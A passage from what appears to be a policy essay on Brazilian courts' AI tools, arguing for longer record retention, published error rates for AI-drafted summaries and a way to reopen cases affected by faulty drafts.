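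Privacy rules can conflict with the need to keep records. Systems that courts buy must offer a way to avoid storing prompts or to delete them. This makes sense for a supplier that handles confidential files, but the court should keep its own protected copy. The CNJ's rules also let courts delete bulky old training data a year after replacing it, while a party has two years to seek to set aside a final ruling. The retention period should be at least as long, because a court could otherwise destroy relevant evidence before that deadline.

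An auditor could work from confidential records, but the public needs aggregate figures. The CNJ's rules require courts to publish each AI tool's results, performance and risk of errors. No high court, including the STJ and the STF, appears to regularly publish error rates for AI summaries or drafts. Suppliers are no more open than the courts. Learned Hand's developer, for example, says it tests for accuracy and bias but had not published any results by May 2026.

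For each type of appeal, a useful report would give the share of sampled drafts that omitted arguments or contained unsupported citations, and state how many of these errors reached signed decisions. If reviewers found errors in 30 of 1,000 randomly chosen drafts, the court could report a rate of 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

The same records would let a court find everyone affected by a fault. Suppose auditors find that a shared command omitted the last argument in every appeal for three months. The court could search its log for that command, reread the appeals and notify the parties. By then, most parties would have missed the deadline for an internal appeal. Brazilian judges may correct clerical and arithmetical errors at any time, but an unanswered argument is neither, so each appellant would probably have to bring a separate action to set the ruling aside.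 Congress could instead let the court reopen these cases on its own initiative, with a deadline that runs from when the parties receive the notice.
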